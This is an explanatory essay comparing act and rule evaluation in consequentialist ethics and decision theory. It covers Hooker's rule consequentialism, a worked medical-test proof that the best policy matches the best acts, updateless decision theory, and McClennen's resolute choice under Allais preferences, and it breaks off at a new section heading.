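# Acts and rules in decision theory, and why the distinction is less settled than in consequentialist ethics

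## Acts and rules in ethics, and the question for decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Decision theorists take the wants as fixed and ask which choice serves them best. For this reason Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, places decision theory under instrumental rationality, which concerns means rather than ultimate ends. Many decision theorists add that it covers moral choices as well as self-interested ones.

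Most decision theorists evaluate acts. They list what the agent could do now, estimate how well each option would turn out, and recommend the best. A smaller group evaluates something more general, such as a plan for a series of choices or a settled way of choosing, and judges single acts by whether they fit it. Moral philosophers have long argued over a similar pair of options. George Berkeley wrote in 1712 that the public good should guide people when they frame moral laws but not in their ordinary actions, which should follow those laws. Philosophers now call the two positions in ethics act consequentialism and rule consequentialism, and they broadly agree on how to define each and on the objections to it. Decision theory has several views that resemble rule consequentialism, but none is generally accepted as its counterpart.

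### Expected utility

Both fields use the same arithmetic for choices under uncertainty. Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, the moral philosopher Brad Hooker (2020) gives the example of an act with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth −3. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 2 and −1.8, which add up to an expected utility of 0.2. If the only alternative is to do nothing, for a certain 0, an agent who maximises expected utility takes the gamble, although a loss is more likely than a gain. Moral philosophers make the same calculation using the overall good instead of the agent's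 own utility, and usually call the result expected value.

### A promise slightly better broken

Consequentialists in ethics assess acts, rules and institutions solely by how good their consequences are. Utilitarians are consequentialists who count only well-being as good. Act consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have better consequences. Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them.

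The two views agree about most of daily life, since honesty and kept promises usually do more good than their opposites. They part over a case that W. D. Ross devised and that Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, repeats. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for that person. Some other act would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, to whom the agent has promised nothing. Suppose the figures already count every side effect, including any damage to people's trust in promises. Then an act consequentialist has to break the promise, for the sake of one unit. A rule consequentialist asks instead which rule about promises would do most good if people generally accepted it. A rule that released people whenever they saw a gain of one part in a thousand would leave promises nearly useless, because nobody could rely on them. The better rule is stricter, and under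 it the agent must keep this promise too. (Ross himself was no rule consequentialist. He thought a promise had moral weight of its own.)

Eggleston distinguishes act from rule utilitarianism by their structure. Both make the rightness of an act depend on well-being, but act utilitarianism does so directly and rule utilitarianism does so through rules. Things other than rules could play this intermediate role. A motive utilitarian, for instance, counts an act as right if it would flow from the motives that would do the most good if people generally had them. Philosophers are referring to this structural difference when they contrast direct with indirect evaluation.

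### Hooker's formulation

The definition of rule consequentialism above leaves many details open, and much of the work since the 1950s has tried to settle them. In the version Hooker favours in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the code of rules that determines which acts are wrong is, roughly, the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

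Internalising a rule means letting it shape one's motives and dispositions, not just memorising or obeying it. Early rule consequentialists counted only the effects of obedience, but rules can also do good or harm apart from the acts they produce. If people could become perfectly impartial only by ceasing to love anyone in particular, they would become apathetic, and that would be a loss whatever they then did. The effort of teaching a rule also counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) illustrates this with a simple code that is worth *n* once people accept it and a more demanding one that is worth *n* + 5. If teaching the simple code takes away 1 and teaching the demanding code takes away 7, the simple code is better, by *n* − 1 to *n* − 2.

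The phrase "overwhelming majority" makes room for rules about wrongdoers. If everybody had fully absorbed the code, there would be no crimes, so rules of punishment would bring no benefit, and the effort of teaching them would count against including them. Theorists therefore imagine a society in which some people reject the code, and often set acceptance at 90 per cent, an admittedly arbitrary figure. The restriction to new generations keeps existing prejudice out of the calculation. Adults brought up to discriminate by religion would find tolerance hard to learn, and Hooker thinks that difficulty should not count against a tolerant code.

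Hooker judges rules by their expected value, meaning what people could reasonably have expected, rather than their actual value. He imagines a society that relaxes its sexual rules for the sake of harmless pleasure, after which a disease that nobody foresaw spreads through the population. The new rules turn out badly, but it would be absurd to blame people for following them, and Hooker ties wrongness closely to blame. He leaves unresolved whose expectations should count (the agent's own, the average person's, or the experts').

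Giving priority to the worst off can reverse the ranking of two codes. Suppose that under the first code 10,000 people have 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 have 10 each, for a total of 1,010,000. Under the second, the smaller group has 8 units each and the larger group has 9, for a total of 980,000. If the well-being of the smaller, worse-off group counts double, the totals become 1,020,000 and 1,060,000, so the second code ranks higher. Hooker regards the choice between the weighted and the unweighted sum as open.

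### Collapse, rule worship, incoherence

Critics have pressed three objections against rule consequentialism, and for about thirty years, from the mid-1960s, most philosophers thought that they were fatal.

One objection is that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. Suppose that in some case stealing would do more good than not stealing. Then obeying the rule "do not steal, except in a case like this" has better consequences than obeying "do not steal". The same reasoning applies to every further exception, and once all of them are added, the code requires exactly the acts that act consequentialism requires.

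The reply is based on what happens when people try to internalise a code. Nobody could learn one with endless exceptions, or they could learn it only with enormous effort. People under temptation would persuade themselves that some exception covered them, and their neighbours, knowing this, would stop trusting them. The best code to internalise is therefore fairly short, and it will sometimes require an act that is not the best available. This seems sufficient as a defence of a moral theory for human beings, but it relies on facts about human beings, namely their limited memory, self-serving bias, and need for assurance about what others will do.

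The charge of rule worship comes from J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases. An agent who is short of time or doubts her own impartiality does well to follow it. But if she has worked out the consequences, trusts her working, and knows that breaking the rule would be better in this instance, Smart argues that keeping it is superstition. John Stuart Mill had compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors consult because they cannot do astronomy on deck. In Smart's version, the almanac is right only 99 times in 100, and a navigator who has made the full calculation and is sure of it would be a fool to steer by the almanac instead.

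Smart's moral example is a promise, made to a friend dying on a desert island, to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it cannot weaken public faith in promises, and a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart admits that he would probably keep his word out of habit, but he thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital.

Rule consequentialists answer that the best code would contain a rule to prevent disasters, and that this rule overrides the others. Under it, someone who must take a stranger's car to reach a nuclear plant and avert a meltdown may take the car. The theory does not thereby collapse into act consequentialism, because the disaster rule applies only when the stakes are very large, whereas an act consequentialist would steal or lie for any gain. This answer handles the disaster cases, but it helps less with the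 navigator, or with a promise like Ross's, where the gain is certain but small. There the rule consequentialist must hold that the agent should accept the worse result, and must explain why.

Rule consequentialism is therefore charged with incoherence. If rules matter only because they promote the good, it looks inconsistent to follow one when you know that doing so will not promote the good. Hooker answers by separating the theory from the argument for it. The theory claims only that consequences alone select the rules and that the rules settle which acts are wrong. Neither claim commits anyone to maximising the good above all else. A rule consequentialist doesn't need that commitment personally either. Her deepest moral motive may be to act in ways she can defend impartially, and she may believe that following impartially justified rules is such a way.

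Hooker defends rule consequentialism by appealing to what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, rather than by starting from consequences. Reflective equilibrium is a fit between general principles and the particular moral convictions in which people have most confidence. Most people are confident that murder and promise-breaking can be wrong even when they would do slightly more good, that parents owe special care to their own children, and that people need not ruin themselves to help strangers. Act consequentialism conflicts with these convictions. A list of duties such as Ross's matches them but gives no single principle behind them. Hooker argues that rule consequentialism matches them and gives them all one impartial justification.

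The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this defence is much less secure for someone who came to rule consequentialism from the premise that consequences are what ultimately matter. Such a person does seem to hold the commitment that makes rule-following look inconsistent.

### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Act consequentialists can strongly support rules because they distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. Almost none of them recommend calculating expected value on every occasion. People often lack the information, and gathering it may take more effort than the choice justifies. Hooker describes a commuter who spends months comparing two cheap bicycles and walks to work in the meantime, losing forty-five minutes a day. People also miscalculate,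 usually in their own favour, and would find it hard to trust neighbours who were ready to break any promise whenever their own calculations favoured it. So act consequentialists mostly advise people to follow familiar rules, such as those against lying and stealing, while keeping "whatever has the best consequences" as the criterion of rightness.

On this combined view, a person can act wrongly by following the decision procedure she should follow. For example, an employee's boss asks whether she left early yesterday. She follows the rule against lying and admits it, though she is sure that a lie would go undetected and that the truth will sour relations between them. Her answer is wrong by the act-consequentialist criterion, even though she followed the procedure that act consequentialists recommend. Hooker finds this hard to accept, especially since act consequentialists usually treat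 whether to blame her as a further question, which depends on the effects of blame. Act consequentialists reply that these are separate questions and can have different answers. Smart readily accepts the consequence. He holds that a man who pulls a drowning stranger from a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, and finds that he has saved Hitler, has done the wrong thing but should be praised, because the disposition to rescue the drowning is worth encouraging.

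The best procedure may not be the one that most often finds the best act. Hooker compares a procedure that leads to 990 optimal acts and 10 disasters with one that leads to 1,000 acts, each slightly short of optimal. The second procedure may well produce more good.

Philosophers use "indirect" for two different positions, as Eggleston warns. Rule consequentialism is indirect about rightness, because an act's rightness depends on the rule it falls under. "Indirect utilitarianism" often means act utilitarianism with a rule-based decision procedure, and on that view an act's rightness still depends directly on its own consequences. The distinction between the standard for judging acts and the procedure for choosing them also matters in decision theory, where defenders of the standard theories use it against their rivals.

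### The question for a single agent

Smart says that he conceives of ethics as the study of "how it would be most rational to act", and that an opponent who wants to reserve the word "morality" for something narrower may do so. His question can also be asked without reference to morality, about a single agent who has fixed aims and wants to achieve them as fully as possible. She may judge each available act by its own expected utility at the moment of choice, which is act evaluation. Or she may judge a rule, plan or disposition by its expected utility, and then judge her acts by whether they conform to it, which is rule evaluation.

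All three objections arise again here, and the replies are less convincing in decision theory. The reply to collapse relied on the effort of learning, on temptation and on mutual trust. Decision theorists commonly study an ideal agent who calculates without effort or error, so much of that reply does not apply. The reply to incoherence relied on the absence of any overriding commitment to good results, yet an agent who wants to achieve her aims as fully as possible looks very much like someone with such a commitment. Hooker could also appeal to convictions that most people share about lies and promises, but convictions about the hard cases of decision theory conflict sharply. Greene mentions that one philosopher, Arntzenius, calls people who take the opposite view of one such case "insane".

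Much of a moral code's value comes from many people holding it at once. Hooker calls rule consequentialism collectivist because it ranks codes by what would happen if everybody internalised them. A lone agent's rule also lacks this source of value. If the rule is worth more to her than the separate acts it requires, the extra value must come from elsewhere, perhaps from its influence on her own later choices or from the way other people respond to the kind of agent she is.

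Greene explains how that could happen by comparing decision theory to pharmacology. A pharmacologist varies the drug and records how patients do. A decision theorist can likewise vary the act, hold everything else constant, and work out which act leaves the agent better off. But she can also vary the method by which agents decide, and work out which agents end up better off. The answers can differ when, for example, somebody has predicted how the agent will choose and has acted on the prediction. In 1986, David Gauthier applied the test to ways of choosing, proposing that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Greene groups this proposal with work by McClennen, Meacham and Bratman as attempts to bring rationality closer to success.

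Act evaluation has two main forms. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what the agent believes they would bring about, or in the terms of Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, by her beliefs about their causal connections to possible outcomes. It gives no weight to what an act merely indicates about matters the act cannot affect. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be that the agent had performed them. It weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, while CDT uses what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls causal probabilities. Under EDT, an act's correlation with a good outcome can therefore count in its favor even if the act does not cause that outcome.

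Several things could take the place of the moral rule. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face, given what she would then know. A plan is a policy that she adopts at a particular time for her later choices. A disposition is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way, and other people may be able to detect it. A decision procedure is the method she uses to reach a decision, and a rule of thumb is a procedure that takes little effort and gives good results in most cases. These are easy to confuse, but their effects differ. A disposition can deter a rival before the agent has done anything, whereas a policy, as a mere function, has no effects until somebody adopts or predicts it.

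A rule theory is incomplete until it specifies what it evaluates, over which situations, on what information, and how an act is judged as a result. Hooker's theory specifies all four, though not always precisely. It evaluates codes as people internalise them, over the whole range of situations that a new generation would meet in a society where most people, but not all, accept the code. It uses reasonable expectations, but doesn't quite settle whose. On this theory, an act is wrong whenever the best code forbids it.

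These answers can change which rule is best even when there is only one agent. Suppose she loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting soaked, and it rains on 30 per cent of winter mornings. Over the whole winter, "always carry it" has an average loss of 1 a day and "never carry it" has an average loss of 3, so "always" is the better of these two simple rules. Now suppose that she hears the forecast before she leaves. It is clear on 60 per cent of mornings, and the chance of rain is then only 2 per cent, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.2. A theorist who evaluates the rule over all winter mornings, without the forecast, favours carrying the umbrella, while one who evaluates it over clear mornings only, with the forecast, favours leaving it. A theorist who evaluates full policies can also consider "carry it unless the forecast is clear", which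 has an expected loss of about 0.5 a day and is better than both simple rules.

The remaining question is how the rule relates to the individual act. Suppose she has adopted the rule "always carry it" because she had nothing better to go on, and then hears that today will be clear. She should still take the umbrella if acting rationally means following the rule, but she should leave it at home if the rule was only a rule of thumb.

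## A medical test: when the best plan and the best acts agree

The simple umbrella rules did badly because they ignored the forecast. When a policy can assign a different act to each piece of information, rule evaluation and act evaluation often lead to the same acts. A medical example shows why.

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease that 20 per cent of such patients have. A test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of people with the disease and for 10 per cent of people without it. The treatment helps the sick a great deal and does slight harm to the healthy, so the doctor assigns these utilities:

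| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 |

Without a test, treating would have an expected utility of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 90 = 88 and not treating would have 80, so the doctor would treat everybody.

With the test, four combinations are possible. A patient is sick and tests positive with probability 0.18, sick and negative with 0.02, healthy and positive with 0.08, and healthy and negative with 0.72. Before the result arrives, the doctor can work out the expected utility of treating only patients who test positive:

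0.18 × 80 + 0.08 × 90 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.72 × 100 = 93.6

She can compare it with three other policies. The middle columns below show how much of each total comes from positive results and how much from negative ones.

| Policy | From positive results | From negative results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if positive | 21.6 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
| Always treat | 21.6 | 66.4 | 88.0 |
| Never treat | 8.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
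| Treat if negative | 8.0 | 66.4 | 74.4 |

Rule evaluation therefore favours "treat if positive".

Now suppose the doctor makes no plan and waits for the result. The probability of a positive result is 0.26, so after a positive result the chance that the patient is sick is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69 per cent. Treating then has an expected utility of about 83.1 and not treating about 30.8. After a negative result, the chance that the patient is sick is 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or just under 3 per cent. Treating then has an expected utility of about 89.7 and not treating about 97.3. So the doctor treats after a positive result and doesn't after a negative one, as the best policy requires.

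### The proof

The entries under "From positive results" depend only on what the doctor does after a positive result, and the same holds for negative results. She gets the highest total by taking the larger number in each column. Each number is the expected utility she would calculate after seeing the result, multiplied by the probability of that result. For example, 21.6 is 83.1 × 0.26, and 8.0 is 30.8 × 0.26. Multiplying two numbers by the same positive probability does not change which is larger.

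The argument works for any number of observations and acts. Let *o* stand for an observation, *s* for a state of the world and *f* for a policy, so that *f(o)* is the act that the policy assigns to *o*. Let *u(a, s)* be the utility of act *a* in state *s*. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(f) = Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o) × u(f(o), s)

The probability of *s* and *o* together equals the probability of *o* times the probability of *s* given *o*, so

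EU(f) = Σₒ P(o) × [Σₛ P(s | o) × u(f(o), s)]

The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the act *f(o)* for an agent who has observed *o*. Each term of the outer sum contains the act for one observation and no other, so the agent can maximise the terms one at a time. If a policy assigns the best act to every observation, no other policy has a higher total. Conversely, if it assigns an inferior act to an observation that has some chance of occurring, replacing that one act raises the total. A policy is therefore optimal if and only if it prescribes, after each observation that might occur, an act that is best given that observation. (An observation with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so an optimal policy may prescribe anything there.)

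Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, proves this result in both directions and applies it to natural selection. In Okasha's example, an animal can stay put, climb a tree or flee, and an alarm indicates whether a predator is near but not whether it is a snake or a leopard. An animal that always stays put has an expected payoff of 5 offspring. One that flees at the alarm, the cautious choice, has 5.67. One that climbs at the alarm has 6.33, because snakes are twice as common as leopards and climbing is the best response to a snake. An animal that inherits a tendency to climb at the alarm follows the best policy without having to calculate anything.

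An older theorem concerns how an agent should revise her beliefs. Suppose she will learn something and then maximise expected utility by her new beliefs. Judged by her present beliefs, no plan for revising them is better than conditionalization, which replaces the probability of each state with its probability given what she has learned. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short proof and credits the original to Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*. As Okasha points out, this leaves open whether she could do better by combining another way of revising beliefs with another way of choosing. The theorem about policies shows that she could not, because any such combination amounts to a function from observations to acts, and no function beats the one that picks the best act after each observation.

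### Several choices in a row

The best plan and the best acts also agree over a series of choices. Suppose the test reduces utility by 2 and the doctor must first decide whether to order it. She could list all six of her plans in advance: treat without testing (88), do nothing without testing (80), or test and follow one of the four policies, each now worth 2 less than before. The best is to test and treat if the result is positive, at 91.6. Or she could work backward from what she would do after each result, find that testing is worth 93.6 − 2 = 91.6, and compare that with 88. She orders the test under either method, and would do so as long as it reduced utility by less than 5.6.

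Decision theorists call the first method, which fixes every act in advance, the normal form of the problem. In the extensive form, the agent makes each choice only on reaching it. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, note that the two forms are equivalent for an agent who maximises expected utility, citing Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000; first published in the 1960s). They examine when the equivalence holds for other ways of choosing. The key property, which they call subtree perfectness, is that the solution to the remaining part of a problem does not depend on the larger problem around it. For example, if someone turns down scones now because she plans to choose ice cream over cake later, she should also choose ice cream over cake if she was never offered scones.

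Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a strategy time consistent if the agent, at each point she actually reaches, can find no better strategy for the rest of the problem. For an agent who never forgets what she has known or done, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent, so it makes no difference whether she decides everything at the start or as she goes along. She can also check a strategy one choice at a time, by asking at each point whether a different act would do better if the rest of the strategy stayed the same.

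### Avocado or hummus

An agent who ranks policies by her earlier beliefs need not ignore what she learns later. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises an objection that relies on the opposite assumption. Functional decision theory (FDT) advises an agent to choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, had commented on a draft that FDT is supposed to do well by expected utility "with respect to the prior", meaning the agent's beliefs before she learns anything in the problem. MacAskill replies with the example of someone who thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by her prior, yet she should obviously take the hummus.

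Demski answers that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Discovering that you like hummus and discovering that you like avocado are different observations, so a policy can assign a different act to each.

Suppose the prior probability that I prefer avocado is 0.7, and that the sandwich I prefer is worth 10 and the other 6. "Always take avocado" has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, "always take hummus" has 7.2, and "taste both, then take the one you like" has 10. The prior makes avocado the better choice only between the two policies that ignore the tasting.

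This seems to be a complete answer to the sandwich example. Demski uses it to explain updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, an agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, and she does not re-rank policies after observing something. She still acts on what she observes, because the policy specifies an act for each case. Demski adds that following the best policy is not always equivalent to updating on the evidence and then choosing. The two methods lead to different choices in some problems with predictors, and MacAskill's doubts about using the prior are harder to answer there.

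### Collapse as a theorem

Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, still discusses collapse into act consequentialism among the objections to rule consequentialism. The usual reply is that people could not learn or trust a code with endless exceptions. That reply does not help here, because a policy may assign any act to any observation, so the set of policies already contains every exception that her evidence could justify. Given the conditions of the proof, rule evaluation collapses into act evaluation by arithmetic.

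*On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* explains that the charge of incoherence arises because rule consequentialism can avoid collapse only by sometimes requiring acts that fail to maximise the good. The doctor's best policy never requires such an act. She treats the same patients whether she follows that policy or judges each case separately, so nobody can accuse her of rule worship. But rule evaluation can be a distinct theory of rational choice only if there are cases in which the theorem's proof fails.

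### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on six conditions, and each of the seven cases that follow lacks one of them.

The agent's preferences must stay fixed and obey expected utility theory. If the doctor will care less about side effects by the afternoon, the plan she makes in the morning may not suit her later. Expected utility theory matters because it lets her evaluate a plan by adding a separate term for each test result, so what she should do after a positive result does not depend on what would have happened after a negative one. This follows from the general principle of independence, which says that when two options have the same outcomes outside some event, a preference between them should not depend on what those shared outcomes are.

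The agreement is hard to keep without independence. In *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Sarin and Wakker (1994) consider an ice-cream vendor whose profits depend on the weather and on the size of the crowd. They prove that her preferences must satisfy independence if she evaluates her options by working backwards and does not care whether a diagram of the problem shows the weather or the crowd first. Some common preferences between gambles, described by the economist Maurice Allais, violate independence.

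A policy must also affect the outcome only through the acts it produces, because the proof uses the same probabilities P(s, o) for every policy. If healthy people stayed away because they heard that the doctor treated everyone who tested positive, her policy would change the mix of patients before she had treated anybody. She could then no longer choose the act for each result separately. Predictors who act on a forecast of the agent's choice cause the same difficulty. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, observes that the classic presentations of expected utility theory deal with "games against nature", in which the agent is uncertain which state the world is in. In such games, the state does not depend on a prediction of her choice.

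For the best plan and the best acts to agree, the doctor must never forget which decision point she has reached. If she could not tell two occasions apart, she would have to assign the same act to both, and the best act for one might be wrong for the other. Piccione and Rubinstein show that in such cases the plan an agent thinks best beforehand can look wrong to her when she carries it out.

The number of choices must be finite. An agent who faces an endless series may improve her position at every step and still end up with a result she would never have chosen.

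For the best plan and the best acts to agree, calculation must take no time or effort, and the rules must distinguish every situation the agent might face. Ten tests with two possible results each have 1,024 combinations, and the agent needs the best act for every one. MacAskill says that considering every possible act and state would take years, and that real people follow rough heuristics instead, much as chess players follow rules about when to bring out the queen. Suppose a hospital can teach its staff only "always treat" or "never treat". The better rule is "always treat", but a doctor who follows it after a negative result gives up about 7.6 units of expected utility.

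Finally, there must be one decision maker. The doctor chooses the policy and carries it out according to her own aims. If a hundred doctors share a limited supply of the drug, each may do best for her own patient by treating after any positive result, but the best policy for the whole group reserves the drug for the most serious cases.

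## A gamble in two stages: resolute, sophisticated and myopic choice

The doctor could judge each test result separately because she maximised expected utility. Many people's preferences do not fit that theory. Allais showed this in 1953 with two choices between lotteries, each of which depends on drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, sets them out as follows:

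| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B, the certain million, over A. Most choose C over D, because a 10 per cent chance is hardly worse than an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. Decision theorists call this combination the Allais preferences.

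No utilities can produce both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, a million a utility of 1, and five million a utility of *u*. An expected utility maximiser prefers B to A only if 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*u*, so *u* must be less than 1.1. She prefers C to D only if 0.10*u* > 0.11, so *u* must be more than 1.1. Together, the preferences violate independence. On tickets 1–89, A gives the same result as B, and C gives the same result as D. On the other eleven tickets, A gives the same results as C, and B gives the same results as D.

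Some theorists try to reconcile the Allais preferences with expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may bring regret that winning nothing from C does not, so the two may be different outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, object that a theorist could excuse any violation of expected utility theory in this way. Thoma adds that somebody could care only about money and still have these preferences.

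### The same lottery, one stage at a time

In a two-stage version that Thoma adapts from the economist Mark Machina, the agent first learns whether one of tickets 1–89 has come up. If it has (probability 0.89), she gets nothing. Otherwise she chooses between a million for certain and a gamble on the remaining eleven tickets, ten of which pay five million.

Planning to gamble gives her a 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 chance of five million, which is lottery C. Planning to take the million gives her lottery D. Since she prefers C to D, she initially plans to gamble. But if she reaches the choice, she has already avoided the 89 losing tickets, and she is comparing a certain million with a gamble that has a 1/11 chance of leaving her with nothing. She now prefers the million because it is certain, a consideration that played no part when she compared C with D.

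To illustrate the reversal with a crude model, suppose she assigns a utility of 1 to a million and 1.5 to five million, and adds 0.5 to the expected utility of any prospect whose result is certain.

| | Judged at the start | Judged on reaching the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 10/11 × 1.5 ≈ 1.36 |
| Take the million | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In the doctor's case, multiplying the later value of an act by the probability of reaching it gave the act's contribution to the plan's value. Here the later value of taking the million is 1.5, and 0.11 × 1.5 is 0.165, but the plan to take it is worth only 0.11. The bonus for certainty applies only after the first draw, so the agent cannot calculate the value of a plan from the values of its parts.

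Some people with Allais preferences would still want to gamble when they reached the choice. They have the same difficulty with a two-stage version of A and B, in which tickets 1–89 pay a million, because they plan to take the certain million but then prefer to gamble. The remaining choice is the same in both versions, so anyone with Allais preferences who treats it the same way in both ends up with A and C or with B and D, never with the B and C they prefer.

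### Three ways through the tree

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz used the story of Ulysses to study conflicts between planning and acting. Ulysses would most like to hear the Sirens and sail home unrestrained, but he expects that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, reads the story in two ways. In the first, the song overpowers Ulysses, as an addictive drug might. In the second, Ulysses stays in control of his choices but reconsiders his plan at every stage according to what he prefers at that point. McClennen is concerned only with the second reading, and he distinguishes three kinds of agent who might face this problem.

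A myopic agent adopts the plan that looks best without asking whether she will carry it out. In the two-stage lottery, she plans to gamble but takes the million when she reaches the choice. She ends up with lottery D, although she preferred C and both were open to her. Agents like this are also easy to exploit, because someone who can predict their changes of mind can offer them a series of trades that they will accept one by one and that together make them certain to lose money.

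A sophisticated agent works backward. She predicts that she would take the million, and concludes that the plan to gamble is not really available. If nobody can help her, she accepts D. But suppose an acquaintance offers to place the gamble on her behalf, irrevocably, for a fee that she must pay whichever ticket comes up. If the fee lowers her utility by 0.01, binding herself is worth 0.14 to her and staying free is worth 0.11, so she accepts the offer. She would accept any fee that lowered her utility by less than 0.04.

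A resolute agent also plans to gamble, and when she reaches the choice she gambles, because that was the best plan. Her prospect at the start is worth the full 0.15. She wins on the same tickets as the sophisticated agent who paid the fee, and on every ticket she is better off by the amount of the fee.

### McClennen's case for resolute choice

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) centres on this comparison. It addresses "a very specific problem" (chapter *Connections*, 1990), that of an agent who evaluates gambles in a way that departs from expected utility. The 1993 article extends the argument to agents like Ulysses whose preferences change.

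McClennen rejects separability, a principle closely related to Huntley and Troffaes's subtree perfectness. Separability requires the agent, at any point she reaches, to choose as she would if the rest of the problem were a new one. An agent who obeys it will take the million after surviving the first draw, because she would take it if somebody offered her the same choice on its own.

McClennen still accepts that an agent should judge her options by their consequences. But this principle alone doesn't settle what she should do if she ranks the consequences one way when she plans and another way when she acts. The conclusion that only the later ranking counts also requires separability. A resolute agent, who rejects separability, can still respond to evidence. She may drop a plan when she learns something unexpected about the outcomes, but not when everything has gone as she foresaw.

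The positive argument treats the earlier and later self as two people with partly conflicting interests. Two people who cannot trust each other may both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and McClennen, following the economist Menahem Yaari, says the same of a sophisticated agent's successive selves. The philosopher Adrian Piper illustrates the point in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with Irene, who plans a diet, expects to abandon it, and is therefore inclined to have her dentist wire her jaw shut.

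| | Stick to diet | Have jaw wired | Abandon diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when she plans | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when she is hungry | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Both the earlier and the later Irene are better off if the earlier one can rely on the later one. They then get 5 and 3. Otherwise the earlier Irene goes to the dentist, and they get 4 and 1. The same is true of the lottery, where the later self would rather gamble without having paid a fee than gamble after paying one.

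However, both selves gain only in comparison with binding. The hungry Irene would do even better by abandoning the diet, which would give her 5, and once the day of the appointment has passed, she no longer has to fear the dentist. The argument gives Irene a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to refuse the cake.

McClennen replies that only the sophisticated agent's own way of choosing keeps her from the better result, so she has a reason to change it. Decision theorists already accept a similar argument against myopia. They assume that an agent who sees that myopia leaves her worse off can learn to look ahead, and McClennen thinks she can learn to be resolute for the same reason. Besides requiring a fee, binding takes away her freedom and her ability to adapt. Ulysses's crew, for example, could mutiny while he is tied to the mast. The parallel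 with myopia seems to me incomplete, because an agent who gives up myopia only has to predict herself better, whereas one who becomes resolute must sometimes pass over the option she would now prefer.

McClennen also refuses to explain resoluteness by a taste for keeping to plans. Some people may have that taste, but then keeping the plan is part of what they want, and keeping it is already the right choice by ordinary act evaluation. He wants to show that an agent can have "a reason, as opposed to merely a preference" for taking earlier decisions into account. The resolute agent behaves as if she valued carrying out plans, but she carries them out because doing so serves her other aims.

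According to McClennen, an agent who doubts her own capacity to choose rationally has a weaker case for being resolute, and the argument covers only certain kinds of problem. Resolute choice also requires more computation, as Jaffray describes in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013). Without separability, an agent can no longer solve a problem by working backward from the end. If any of twenty signals might arrive, with two possible acts after each, separable preferences would let the doctor find her best plan with twenty separate comparisons. A resolute agent with Allais preferences may have to compare more than a million whole plans.

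### The case for separability

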